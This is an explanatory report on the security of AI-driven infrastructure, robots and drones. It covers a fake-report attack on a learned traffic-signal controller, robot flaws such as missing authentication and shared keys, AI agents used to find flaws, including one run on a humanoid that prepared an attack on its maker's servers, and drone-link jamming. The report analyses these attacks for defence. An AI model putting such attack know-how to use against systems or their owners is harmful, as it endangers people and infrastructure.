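The attacks on grid controllers assume a capable attacker, but an October 2026 experiment on traffic lights suggests that a much weaker one can be enough. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a junction in Cologne using its recorded layout and traffic demand. Vehicles or roadside devices reported the queues by radio, and a learned controller set the lights every ten seconds. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timer, which explains why a city might want such a controller.

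The attacker in this experiment controls the reports from one approach road, cannot see traffic on the others and can only add cars that do not exist. Ten phantom cars per lane raised the average wait across the junction to 15.4 seconds, and twenty raised it to 27.2. Because the controller gave the attacker's road more green time, ten phantom cars per lane cut the average wait there from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other roads from 3.2 to 14.8.

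In the first attack, the attacker trained an imitation of the controller to choose the most effective false reports. But an attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the longest queue allowed caused waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds, at least as long as those caused using the imitation. Five other controllers, trained separately in the same way, were also vulnerable.

The weakness lies in trusting the reports, and a more robust model would remove only part of it. Encrypting the reports does not solve the problem either, because the attacker may hold a compromised device's valid credentials. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reports are plausible, for example against a physical limit on how fast a queue can grow, but they have not yet tested this. They studied one junction, so it is still unclear whether neighbouring signals would contain or spread the disruption.

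### From the simulator to a real plant

These experiments make the attack easier than it would be in practice. The false data go straight into the controller's input, whereas a real attacker would first have to break into the plant's network or compromise a device that reports to it. Chung and Zhang's attacker also has the complete model, which a utility would presumably guard. The simulated grids have at most a few hundred buses, follow their equations exactly, and have no engineer on shift who could notice an odd reading and call the substation.

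Real grids also have protective relays, which disconnect an overloaded line without waiting for central software. A bad decision by a controller might then take out only one line instead of the whole grid, although a series of such disconnections can spread an outage. The percentages and breach counts from these studies are evidence that the weakness exists, but they are poor estimates of the damage an attacker would do in practice.

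As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed attack on a learned controller in a working utility. The July water attacks hit ordinary PLCs. This offers little reassurance, because few utilities seem to have given a learned model direct control, and an attack that leaves the residual unchanged would raise no alarm for operators to report. The most instructive real event so far was an accident involving taxis.

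### The San Francisco stoppage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a confirmation request to a remote worker before the car moves. The company added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

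According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the outage zone, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stoppages with cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the zone, so some must have stopped more than once.

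Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all were on duty, each had more than 11 cars in the zone to look after. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

Much of the burden fell on the city. People retrieved at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

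Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of stuck cars. He sent the first text, about a car in the way of a fire truck, at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

Stopping to ask is a sensible failsafe for a single car, but on 20 December it became a common-mode failure because hundreds of cars with the same software met the same condition at once and depended on the same small group of people. The cars also got in each other's way. According to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. An attacker who could darken enough traffic lights would have had the same effect without touching Waymo's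 software.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should help in the next blackout, but it also adds an input that an attacker might falsify. It doesn't help in other rare conditions, such as floods. On 18 November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

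Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted federal rules on remote operations, including rules on backup staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail.

### Testing the December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners published their guidance on AI in operational technology 17 days before the blackout. It is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, not taxi companies, but its four principles apply to most of the failures described here. The first is to understand AI and its risks and train staff. The second is to ask whether a plant needs AI at all and who controls its data. The third covers governance and testing, and the fourth calls for human oversight and failsafes.

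The agencies' advice to watch for anomalies and set safe operating limits is of limited help against a false data injection attack. False readings of the form Hc are consistent with one another, so an anomaly detector that checks only for consistency will pass them. The recommendation to compare a model's output with alternative sensors is more useful, provided that the attacker cannot alter those sensors as well. The protected meter in the toy grid is such a sensor.

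The agencies also favour a one-way flow of data from the plant to the AI system. This keeps intruders out of the plant but does not stop false readings from reaching the AI system.

The testing advice fits learned controllers better. Owners should include adversarial inputs and poisoned training data in their threat models, test models in simulation before use, and have specialists attack them regularly. Chung and Zhang's results suggest that such work helps, at least against the attacks that testers think of.

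The agencies rely most on human oversight. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. With a person in the loop, an attacker has to mislead that person as well as the model. But there must be enough people to respond. During the San Francisco stoppage on 20 December, the people in the loop had the authority to advise every car but were too few to answer in time. A utility that relies on operators to approve a model's actions needs enough of them to handle requests from every site at once, because an attacker would choose to strike when demand is that high.

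The last resort is to switch the AI off. The agencies ask owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. At the Cologne junction, switching to the fixed timer would have made drivers wait longer, an average of 38.9 seconds compared with 27.2 seconds under the attack with twenty phantom cars. A city might reasonably leave the compromised controller running while it looked for the false reports. The case for falling back is much stronger in a power or water plant, where a wrong action can damage equipment or hurt people. But conventional automation also needs readings, and switching to it helps very little if they come from the same falsified meters.

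## Taking over robots through their apps, wireless links and cloud servers

A mobile robot carries its controller with it, whereas a power plant's controllers usually stay in one building, behind any firewalls the owner has installed. The robot's operator controls it through a phone or tablet app, over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or the mobile network, and many robots also stay connected to their maker's cloud servers. An attacker who gets into one of these channels does not need to falsify sensor readings, because the robot will carry out the attacker's commands as if they came from its owner.

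### Three flaws in a military robot dog

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot made by the US company Ghost Robotics. Armed forces and security teams use it, and in 2023 one walked a simulated route mission for the US Air Force. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, disclosed three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot.

According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page without a password. From there they could watch the live cameras, steer the robot, and manage its satellite and laser sensors. They could also trigger its emergency stop, a safety feature, to halt a patrol.

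Another flaw let an attacker with a modified copy of the app connect while the real operator was using the robot, watch the video and control some of the robot's functions. The operator stayed connected and had no sign that anyone else was there.

The remaining flaw was that messages between the app and the robot had no cryptographic check on who had sent them or whether they had been changed on the way. An attacker on the same network could therefore intercept and alter them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of this flaw, the attacker could disconnect the original controller, open an unauthorised connection and prevent the operator from regaining control.

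INCIBE rated the severity of the flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10 and recorded no known attacks using them. To exploit any of them, an attacker would first have to be on the robot's own network, which normally means being within Wi-Fi range. A sentry robot inside a fenced base is therefore a harder target than one on patrol outside.

That condition was easier to meet in an earlier version. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published the previous October, covered three other flaws in version 0.27.2. The worst, which scored 9.2 for severity, was that the robot's commands had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could record the traffic, impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. Operators could connect to the robot over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. The other two flaws helped an attacker get onto the robot's network,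 either through its unprotected physical ports or with Wi-Fi credentials that researchers found inside the app. The two advisories cover different versions, so an attacker may not be able to use the older flaws to reach the newer ones.

There is no public record of a fix for the July flaws. INCIBE wrote on the day it published them that no solution had been reported, as it had for the 2025 flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I., a small British news site, repeated this in *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* on 4 December 2026. Some flaw trackers may suggest otherwise, because MITRE's *CVE 2026 12991*, a record in the international list of known flaws, labels its link to INCIBE's advisory as a "patch", although the advisory contains none. Ghost Robotics may have updated its military customers' robots without announcing it.

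### The mistakes behind these flaws

The Vision 60's flaws are ordinary ones. Researchers keep finding the same mistakes in lawnmowers, vacuum cleaners and humanoid robots.

The simplest mistake is to leave out authentication, as with the industrial protocols that let anyone stop a pump. Robots can inherit this flaw from the software they are built on. The Vision 60 runs on ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, which by default does not check who is joining the robot's internal network. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. All three had important interfaces without authentication. The window cleaner accepted motor commands from any Bluetooth device in range, so an attacker might have switched off the suction that holds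 it to the glass.

Makers also put the same secret (a password, key or certificate that proves who is connecting) into every unit. Loading identical software onto every robot is cheaper than giving each one its own secret, but anyone who extracts the secret from one robot has it for all of them. The lawnmower had this flaw, and credentials from a single machine let the researchers see 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them.

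Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, also relied on fixed encryption keys, and that some of its login credentials were the same on every device. The robot also sent data about its condition to outside servers without asking the owner. He still gave the G1 a B overall, because its maker had built several layers of defence.

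He then ran an AI agent on the G1 itself. The agent mapped Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them, which he did not carry out. His conclusion that humanoids are "pre-positioned cyber weapons" goes well beyond this test, in which the servers rejected the agent's early connection attempts. But the test shows that an intruder can use a robot on an office network to explore that network.

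Robots are also vulnerable during set-up. A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password, which the owner usually sends over Bluetooth. The robot has no obvious way to recognise its owner at that point, so the easiest design is to trust anyone nearby.

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. The robots all used the same keys, so anyone who knew the keys could take full control of a robot within Bluetooth range. Unitree later told customers that it had completed most of the fixes.

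In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which affects the G1 EDU, a separate model of the humanoid. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from anyone nearby, but later steps required a key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud service supplied the key after checking that the user had a valid Unitree account, but it did not check that the user owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). With the key, Laflamme could exploit a programming error in the set-up software and take over the computer that controls the robot's movement.

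Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware fixed the remaining errors. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

UniBLEed depended on a gap between authentication, which establishes who a user is, and authorisation, which decides what that user may do. A cloud service that authenticates its users but does not check which robots they may control will let any customer control any other customer's robot.

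In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he found that he could control about 6,700 Romos around the world and see their live video and floor plans. DJI issued updates and reportedly paid him $30,000, but some concerns remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN.

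Shark's vacuums had a similar problem. Each one had its own digital certificate, but a researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he also saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one region, but this does not show that he could have controlled them all. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem on its servers by 20 July 2026, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reported.

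Attackers can sometimes gain access through a manufacturer's own remote-access channel. In May 2026, the tracking service Vulners listed a flaw in the software of Yarbo, a US maker of robots that mow lawns and do other yard work. Version 2.3.9 contained a hidden remote-access channel with weak authentication, which could let outsiders in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Running a robot's learned model on a separate computer adds one more server to protect. Hugging Face's LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for training robots, allows this setup, with the computer sending actions to the robot. In April 2026, according to OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), anyone who could reach that computer could run their own code on it without logging in, and no patch was yet available. An attacker who did so could replace the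 model's output without needing an adversarial example to fool the model.

### How often robots have these flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Its first analysis, summarised by Modern Robotics & A.I., uses data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could use 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Attackers could use 167 (65.5%) of the database's 255 robot-specific flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user.

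The group confirmed a fix for only 127 of the robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. It also judged that 81 robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety. This figure does not count attacks or injuries.

VicOne, a security firm that sells protection for robots, helped to build the database. It calls the community "vendor-neutral" in its announcement, but the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory as organisers of the community's robot-hacking village. VicOne benefits if buyers think robots are insecure, so its involvement is a reason to check how the group classified each flaw.

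The percentages also cover only flaws that researchers found and published, and researchers tend to study robots that they can afford and attack from a desk. Cheap vacuums with cloud accounts are therefore probably overrepresented, and the share of flaws that work remotely is likely higher than it would be in a random sample of robots. The fix rate may understate how many flaws were fixed, because some makers do not publish their fixes, as may be the case with Ghost Robotics and the Vision 60.

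### One secret and a thousand robots

When robots share a secret, a weakness in one robot can compromise all of them, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose an army owns 1,000 robots and any one secret has a 1% chance of leaking. A leaked secret lets the enemy take over every robot that uses it, so if all the robots share one secret, there is a 1% chance that the enemy can take over all 1,000.

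If each robot has its own secret, the army should expect to lose 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 robots. If all of them share one secret, there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of losing none, which also averages 10. But the two cases are very different for the army:

| | Separate secrets | One shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing no robots | about 0.004% | 99% |
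| Chance of losing more than 20 | less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

If each robot has its own secret and leaks are independent, the army will almost certainly lose a few robots and can plan for that by buying spares. An army whose robots all share one secret will probably lose none for a long time, and then may lose all of them at once. Expected losses are a poor guide when the worst case is that an entire force stops working or falls under enemy control during a battle.

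The example also understates the risk of a shared secret, because it assumes that one shared secret is as hard to steal as one separate secret. In practice every robot contains the shared secret, so an attacker can try to extract it from any of them. If the chance of success is 1% for each robot and the attacker can try all 1,000, the chance that the shared secret leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. The army would then almost certainly lose all its robots, compared with still only about 10 if each had a separate secret.

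Separate secrets protect a fleet only if they can't all leak together. Suppose the maker stores all 1,000 on one server, which has its own 1% chance of leaking them. Each robot is then safe only if neither its own secret nor the server leaks, so expected losses rise to 1,000 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 19.9 robots. There is also again a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet at once. In UniBLEed, a robot's own key did not protect it because Unitree's server would give the key to another customer.

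Central servers do have one advantage for defenders. SharkNinja and Unitree could each close the gap on their own servers, without waiting for owners to install anything. A secret built into every robot is much harder to replace, because each robot needs an update and many owners never install one. Attackers are still trying to use a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, according to Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026), which draws on the security firm Zscaler's study of its customers' traffic.

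The security company Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises fleet owners to restrict what their robots can reach on the network and to plan how to keep working if they have to take a whole fleet offline. Such a plan matters for any fleet whose robots run the same software, because giving each robot its own secret does not protect against a programming error they all share.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

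In the cases above, the attacker has to reach each robot or the server that connects them. With a worm, the attacker only has to take over one machine, which then looks for others with the same flaw and takes them over too. Mirai, malware that uses infected devices such as routers and cameras to flood websites with traffic, has spread this way for a decade. It still made up 92.9% of the different malicious programs that Zscaler blocked in the year to August 2026. Many robots have the same weak passwords and missing updates as the devices Mirai infects.

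Whether a worm spreads widely depends on how many new machines each infected one infects on average. If each robot infects two more, one infected robot leads to more than 1,000 after nine rounds. If each infects only half a robot on average, the worm dies out after infecting about two in total. With Bluetooth, this number depends on how many vulnerable robots come within range of one another. A warehouse or military depot full of identical robots could sustain a worm, whereas robots in separate homes often could not.

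UniPwn's discoverers warned that a compromised Unitree robot could infect others in Bluetooth range. Laflamme made the same claim for UniBLEed and tested it, but only with two G1 robots in one room. The test shows that the attack can pass from one robot to another, but it gives little evidence of how far the attack would spread among robots that move around, run different firmware or are switched off for part of the day.

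To infect the next robot, an attacker using UniBLEed needed that robot's key from Unitree's cloud service, so the July fix stopped the version that Laflamme had demonstrated. UniPwn relied on keys that all the robots already shared, so Unitree could not have stopped it just by changing a server.

The closest thing to a real case is a demonstration of ransomware, malware that disables a machine until the owner pays. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the security firm's researchers infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots in 2018, stopping their normal work and disabling the factory reset. There is no sign that criminals have copied this on a large scale. A 2025 study by Mayoral-Vilches cites a review that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot.

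### RAND's warning about millions of robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, considered what would happen if an attacker exploited a flaw shared by many robots across a whole country. They warn that millions of robots, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines, may be "a software update away" from serving an enemy equipped with AI.

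The worst case that Vermeer and colleagues describe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas storage tanks, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services would use and locomotives block the railway. Vermeer and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would make this much easier, because it could break into many systems and then direct the robots without a human pilot for each. They cite no attack of this kind and note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

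Despite this warning, they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think owners and makers could reduce the risks by properly applying existing good practice for networked machines. They recommend first designing robots to fail safely, then requiring a minimum level of security, and finally using law to restrict the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They also advise against giving a robot abilities its job does not need, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid.

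Several of their proposals would have stopped attacks described above. One is that robots accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers over an encrypted link, which would have fixed all three of the Vision 60 flaws from July. Another is that robots install updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Attackers could not then push a malicious update to a moving fleet by radio, though an attacker who controlled the maker's update server could still send one when the robots next charged.

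Other proposals could create new vulnerabilities. Vermeer and colleagues want robots to obey radio signals that tell them to keep away from a sensitive site or shut down safely. If the signals aren't authenticated, an attacker could imitate them and clear a whole area of robots, much as the Vision 60's open emergency stop would have let an attacker stop a single robot. Authenticating them would require every site that sends the signals to hold a secret that every robot accepts, so a leak would create the same problem as the shared secret in the army's fleet.

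Research supports RAND's view that known methods would prevent many attacks, but also shows that makers do not reliably use them. IOActive recommended encryption, authentication and secure default settings in 2017, after finding nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers. Nine years later, the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner all lacked these basic controls.

Robot makers differ in how they respond to reports of security flaws. Of the six that IOActive contacted in 2017, four replied. Two promised fixes that they never made, and one patch took more than a year. In 2026 the exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, told researchers that it was not accepting such reports. Unitree paid Laflamme $6,700 for his findings, and he praised its security team for responding quickly. A maker that pays for reports has a better chance of fixing a flaw before an attacker finds it, and AI is shortening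 the time makers have to do so.

### How AI changes the search for flaws

Finding a flaw in a robot used to require knowledge of its wireless protocols, its firmware and frameworks such as ROS. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tested how much of this work an AI agent could do. They gave their agent, CAI, the names of three consumer robots but no technical documents. It looked for ways to connect to each robot, tested them for weaknesses and tried to show that the weaknesses could be exploited.

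With this help, the team found 38 flaws, 30 of them of high or critical severity, in about seven hours. They estimated that experts would have needed 33 hours without the agent. Three agents can work at once, so they could finish their work in an afternoon.

The test is weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim, that anyone with an AI tool can now do this. Robot-security researchers, most of them at Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, guided the agent throughout and stepped in when it reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. They did not time the work under controlled conditions or give the tool to beginners. Two of the 38 flaws came from reading the exoskeleton app's code, and nobody showed that they could be exploited.

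The paper's own numbers also suggest that finding these flaws without AI was easier than it claims. It says they would have taken "months of specialized security research", yet it estimates the expert time at 33 hours. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. An expert can quickly discover that a robot has no login. AI may help more by letting people without years of training find such flaws than by saving experts a few days.

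The Romo case is better evidence about non-specialists. Azdoufal, an engineer using an AI tool to build a remote control, accidentally gained access to thousands of vacuums. It is one case, and the fault was so basic that a patient amateur might have found it without AI. But attackers need only a few such faults, and AI lets many more people look for them.

AI is also getting better at finding hard-to-spot flaws in software that robots depend on. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known logic errors in existing software without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. They also found more than a hundred new errors in a part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them. The lawnmower that CAI examined runs on Linux, as do many other robots. Anthropic's test did not involve a robot, but an error in Linux can affect robots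 from several makers at once.

Makers could run the same tools on their own robots before selling them, and would have an advantage over attackers because they hold the source code. But the CAI team argued that agents now find flaws faster than the international cataloguing system can handle. The team chose not to request identifiers for the 38 flaws it found, so databases built on those identifiers won't include them.

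### From household robots to military ones

Most of the robots in these studies clean floors or mow lawns, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to armed robots. Some of the differences make military robots easier to protect. They may use a dedicated radio instead of Bluetooth, and they need not depend on a manufacturer's cloud service, which was the weak point in the Romo and Shark cases. Guards and fences keep strangers away from them much of the time. Armed forces can also require security tests before buying and reject robots that fail.

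The Vision 60 shows that these advantages are not automatic. Armed forces use this robot, yet in 2025 and 2026 researchers found unauthenticated commands, credentials inside an app and a control page without a login, the same mistakes as in consumer robots. Its command protocol is based on MAVLink, an openly documented standard that many drones also use. The published flaws are strong evidence about the product but weaker evidence about any particular army's robots, because outsiders cannot tell whether the military versions run the affected software or how the units that use them set up their networks.

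Armed forces also use ordinary commercial machines. SlashGear noted that in 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using DJI drones because of possible security flaws. Such machines keep their flaws in military service unless someone replaces their software.

War also makes some weaknesses worse. An attacker who wants to study a vacuum cleaner has to buy one, but an enemy can collect broken or crashed robots from the battlefield and open them without worrying about the law. If the robots share a secret, the first one captured may be enough to attack the others. An enemy state also has reason to spend months on a single model, whereas a criminal may lose interest in a fleet of mowers that offers no profit.

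The published record is therefore a poor measure of how secure military robots are. Researchers can buy a G1 or a Romo and publish what they find, but they usually cannot buy an armed robot, and a government that finds a flaw in an enemy's robot has good reason to keep it secret. The small number of published flaws in military robots may reflect this secrecy more than good engineering. RAND's analysis covers hijacked robots inside the United States but leaves out robots that hostile countries build and send to war.

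The little information that does come out is hard to check. In December 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, said his engineers had used AI hacking tools to get into the software of the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone. He said they had then run the software in a simulator until they understood how it found and attacked targets. Kuzyakin has an interest in making Ukrainian drones look vulnerable, and he did not claim that his team had taken control of one in flight. If his account is accurate, his engineers studied the Hornet much as the researchers studied the G1, by taking apart one machine to learn about all the others of the same model.

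## Cutting or entering the link between a drone and its operator

Kuzyakin's engineers studied the Hornet on the ground. To steer one in flight, they would also have had to get into its command link, which is hard if the link has good cryptography. An enemy who fails can still try to block the link.

### What the link carries

The operator's station sends the drone commands, such as a change of course. The drone sends back telemetry (data on its position, speed and battery) and usually live video. Video takes up most of a link's capacity and commands very little, so the need for video often decides which link a drone can use. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, covers all of European Russia but cannot carry high-quality live video, according to the Ukrainian news report *Starshield снова ограничили* (Telegraf).

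Many small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Their radio links reach roughly 15 km, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). Over longer distances, the signal usually has to go through a satellite, a mobile phone network or other drones, and an enemy can attack these too.

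An enemy can jam the link, listen in on it or send their own commands. They can jam it without understanding the messages. To listen in, they need a receiver, and the key if the operator encrypts the link. To send commands, they have to produce messages that the drone accepts as its operator's.

### Why a nearby jammer wins

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. In open air, the strength of the jammer's signal at the drone, compared with the operator's, is

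(jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If an operator 5 km from a drone and a jammer 1 km from it transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal arrives (5 ÷ 1)² = 25 times stronger. A jammer with a twenty-fifth of the operator's power would still match the operator's signal. The jammer's advantage grows as an attack drone approaches its target. When the drone is 100 metres from a vehicle carrying a jammer and the operator is still 5 km away, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times stronger at equal power.

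Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. The drone and its operator switch among many channels in an order that only they know, so the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. With 50 channels, the jammer at 1 km puts only a fiftieth of its power into each, and the ratio falls from 25 to 0.5. It would have to be within about 700 metres of the drone to match the operator's signal. Hills and trees can restore the jammer's advantage by weakening the operator's signal to a low-flying drone.

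Jamming interferes with the receiver. The drone receives the commands, so a jammer near the target blocks those first. The pilot's station receives the video. When the drone is close to its target, it and the jammer are about equally far from the station, so the jammer has little advantage in distance and the pilot may still see the video after losing control.

In *Meatgrinder*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Reynolds (2023) estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They found that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, mostly to defeat drones. The estimate of losses includes drones lost to causes other than jamming, so it gives only a rough idea of how many jamming brings down.

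### Watching the enemy's video

*Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, Wall Street Journal, December 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones with commercial software costing about $26. They could do this because the video was unencrypted. US troops had found the recordings on a captured laptop. American officials had known of the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

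The militants could see what the drones were watching, which might have helped them know when to hide. Officials found no evidence that they had controlled a drone or interfered with a flight, and receiving a broadcast does not by itself let anyone send signals back.

### How a drone recognises its operator

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A link can have encryption without authentication, or the reverse.

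MAVLink, the open standard on which the Vision 60's protocol is based, has an optional authentication feature called signing. The operator's station and the drone share a secret key. The station computes a short code from each message, the time and the key, and sends it with the message. The drone does the same calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. It also ignores messages with old timestamps, so an enemy cannot record a genuine command and replay it later.

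The code is 48 bits long, which allows about 281 trillion possible values. An enemy without the key who sent a thousand guesses a second would need almost 9,000 years on average to get one forged command accepted. But signing protects the link only when it is switched on, and it does not hide the messages from a listener.

An enemy facing a properly authenticated link has to find another way in, such as a key from a captured drone, a software error or access to the operator's computer.

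### Six months inside the operators' chats

Ukrainian hackers at the Fenix cyber centre, helped by volunteers from the intelligence community InformNapalm, broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and into the systems that Russian crews used to monitor attack drones. The hackers could not control the drones, but from mid-2025 to February 2026 they watched routes, missions and internal chats and passed what they saw to Ukraine's forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026).

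InformNapalm says the information helped Ukraine intercept drones and strike command posts and launch sites. The hackers also learned that Russia was routing drones' signals through civilian phone towers in Belarus. Some physical evidence supports their account. The operators' software contained data on drones with serial numbers beginning YY, and decoy drones with such numbers turned up in Poland and Latvia. But the claims about military results come from the people who ran the operation.

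Neither this account nor Nasha Niva's *Ukrainian hackers found out how Russian drone operators use Belarus* (2026) explains why the hackers could not steer the drones. The simplest explanation is that the user accounts had permission to view flights but not to command them. If so, the system separated authentication from authorisation, which Unitree's cloud service failed to do.

Even an encrypted link gives away the position of its transmitters. Russia's Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones, can pass signals to one another, so shooting down a few does not break the connection. The group still needs ground stations to connect it to the operators, and Russia put these on towers 70 to 90 metres high. According to Ukrainian officials cited by DroneXL (2026), Ukraine found several of these stations in Belarus by tracking their radio signals and destroyed them. The officials did not say how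 the stations were destroyed. They said this had eliminated the network in the north, though similar networks elsewhere may have survived.

### The provider's switch

A company that carries the link can cut it without a jammer. By late 2025 Russia was mounting smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on attack drones. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported for CNN, in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, that such drones can get past Ukraine's jamming of satellite navigation and radio signals and strike deeper into the country.

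On 27 January 2026 a drone that Russia reportedly steered over Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Within days SpaceX and Ukraine were cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h. They then set up a whitelist that admitted only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). By 5 February Russian terminals were failing along the whole front.

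Some Russian troops went back to field telephones and to radios that Ukraine monitors, so cutting the link also made some of their communications easier to intercept. One of The Insider's Ukrainian sources reported far fewer Russian reconnaissance flights.

The effect on the ground war is harder to measure. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. But the average for January and February was about 180, so the drop mostly reflects one unusually busy day. Some commanders saw Russian assaults slow down, while the chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Corps noticed no change, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*.

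One Ukrainian officer said the whitelist also disconnected two of her combat positions. A whitelist checks who registered a terminal, which is not always the person using it. Russian forces meanwhile advertised for people in Ukraine willing to register terminals in their own names, according to Thubron (2026), in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*.

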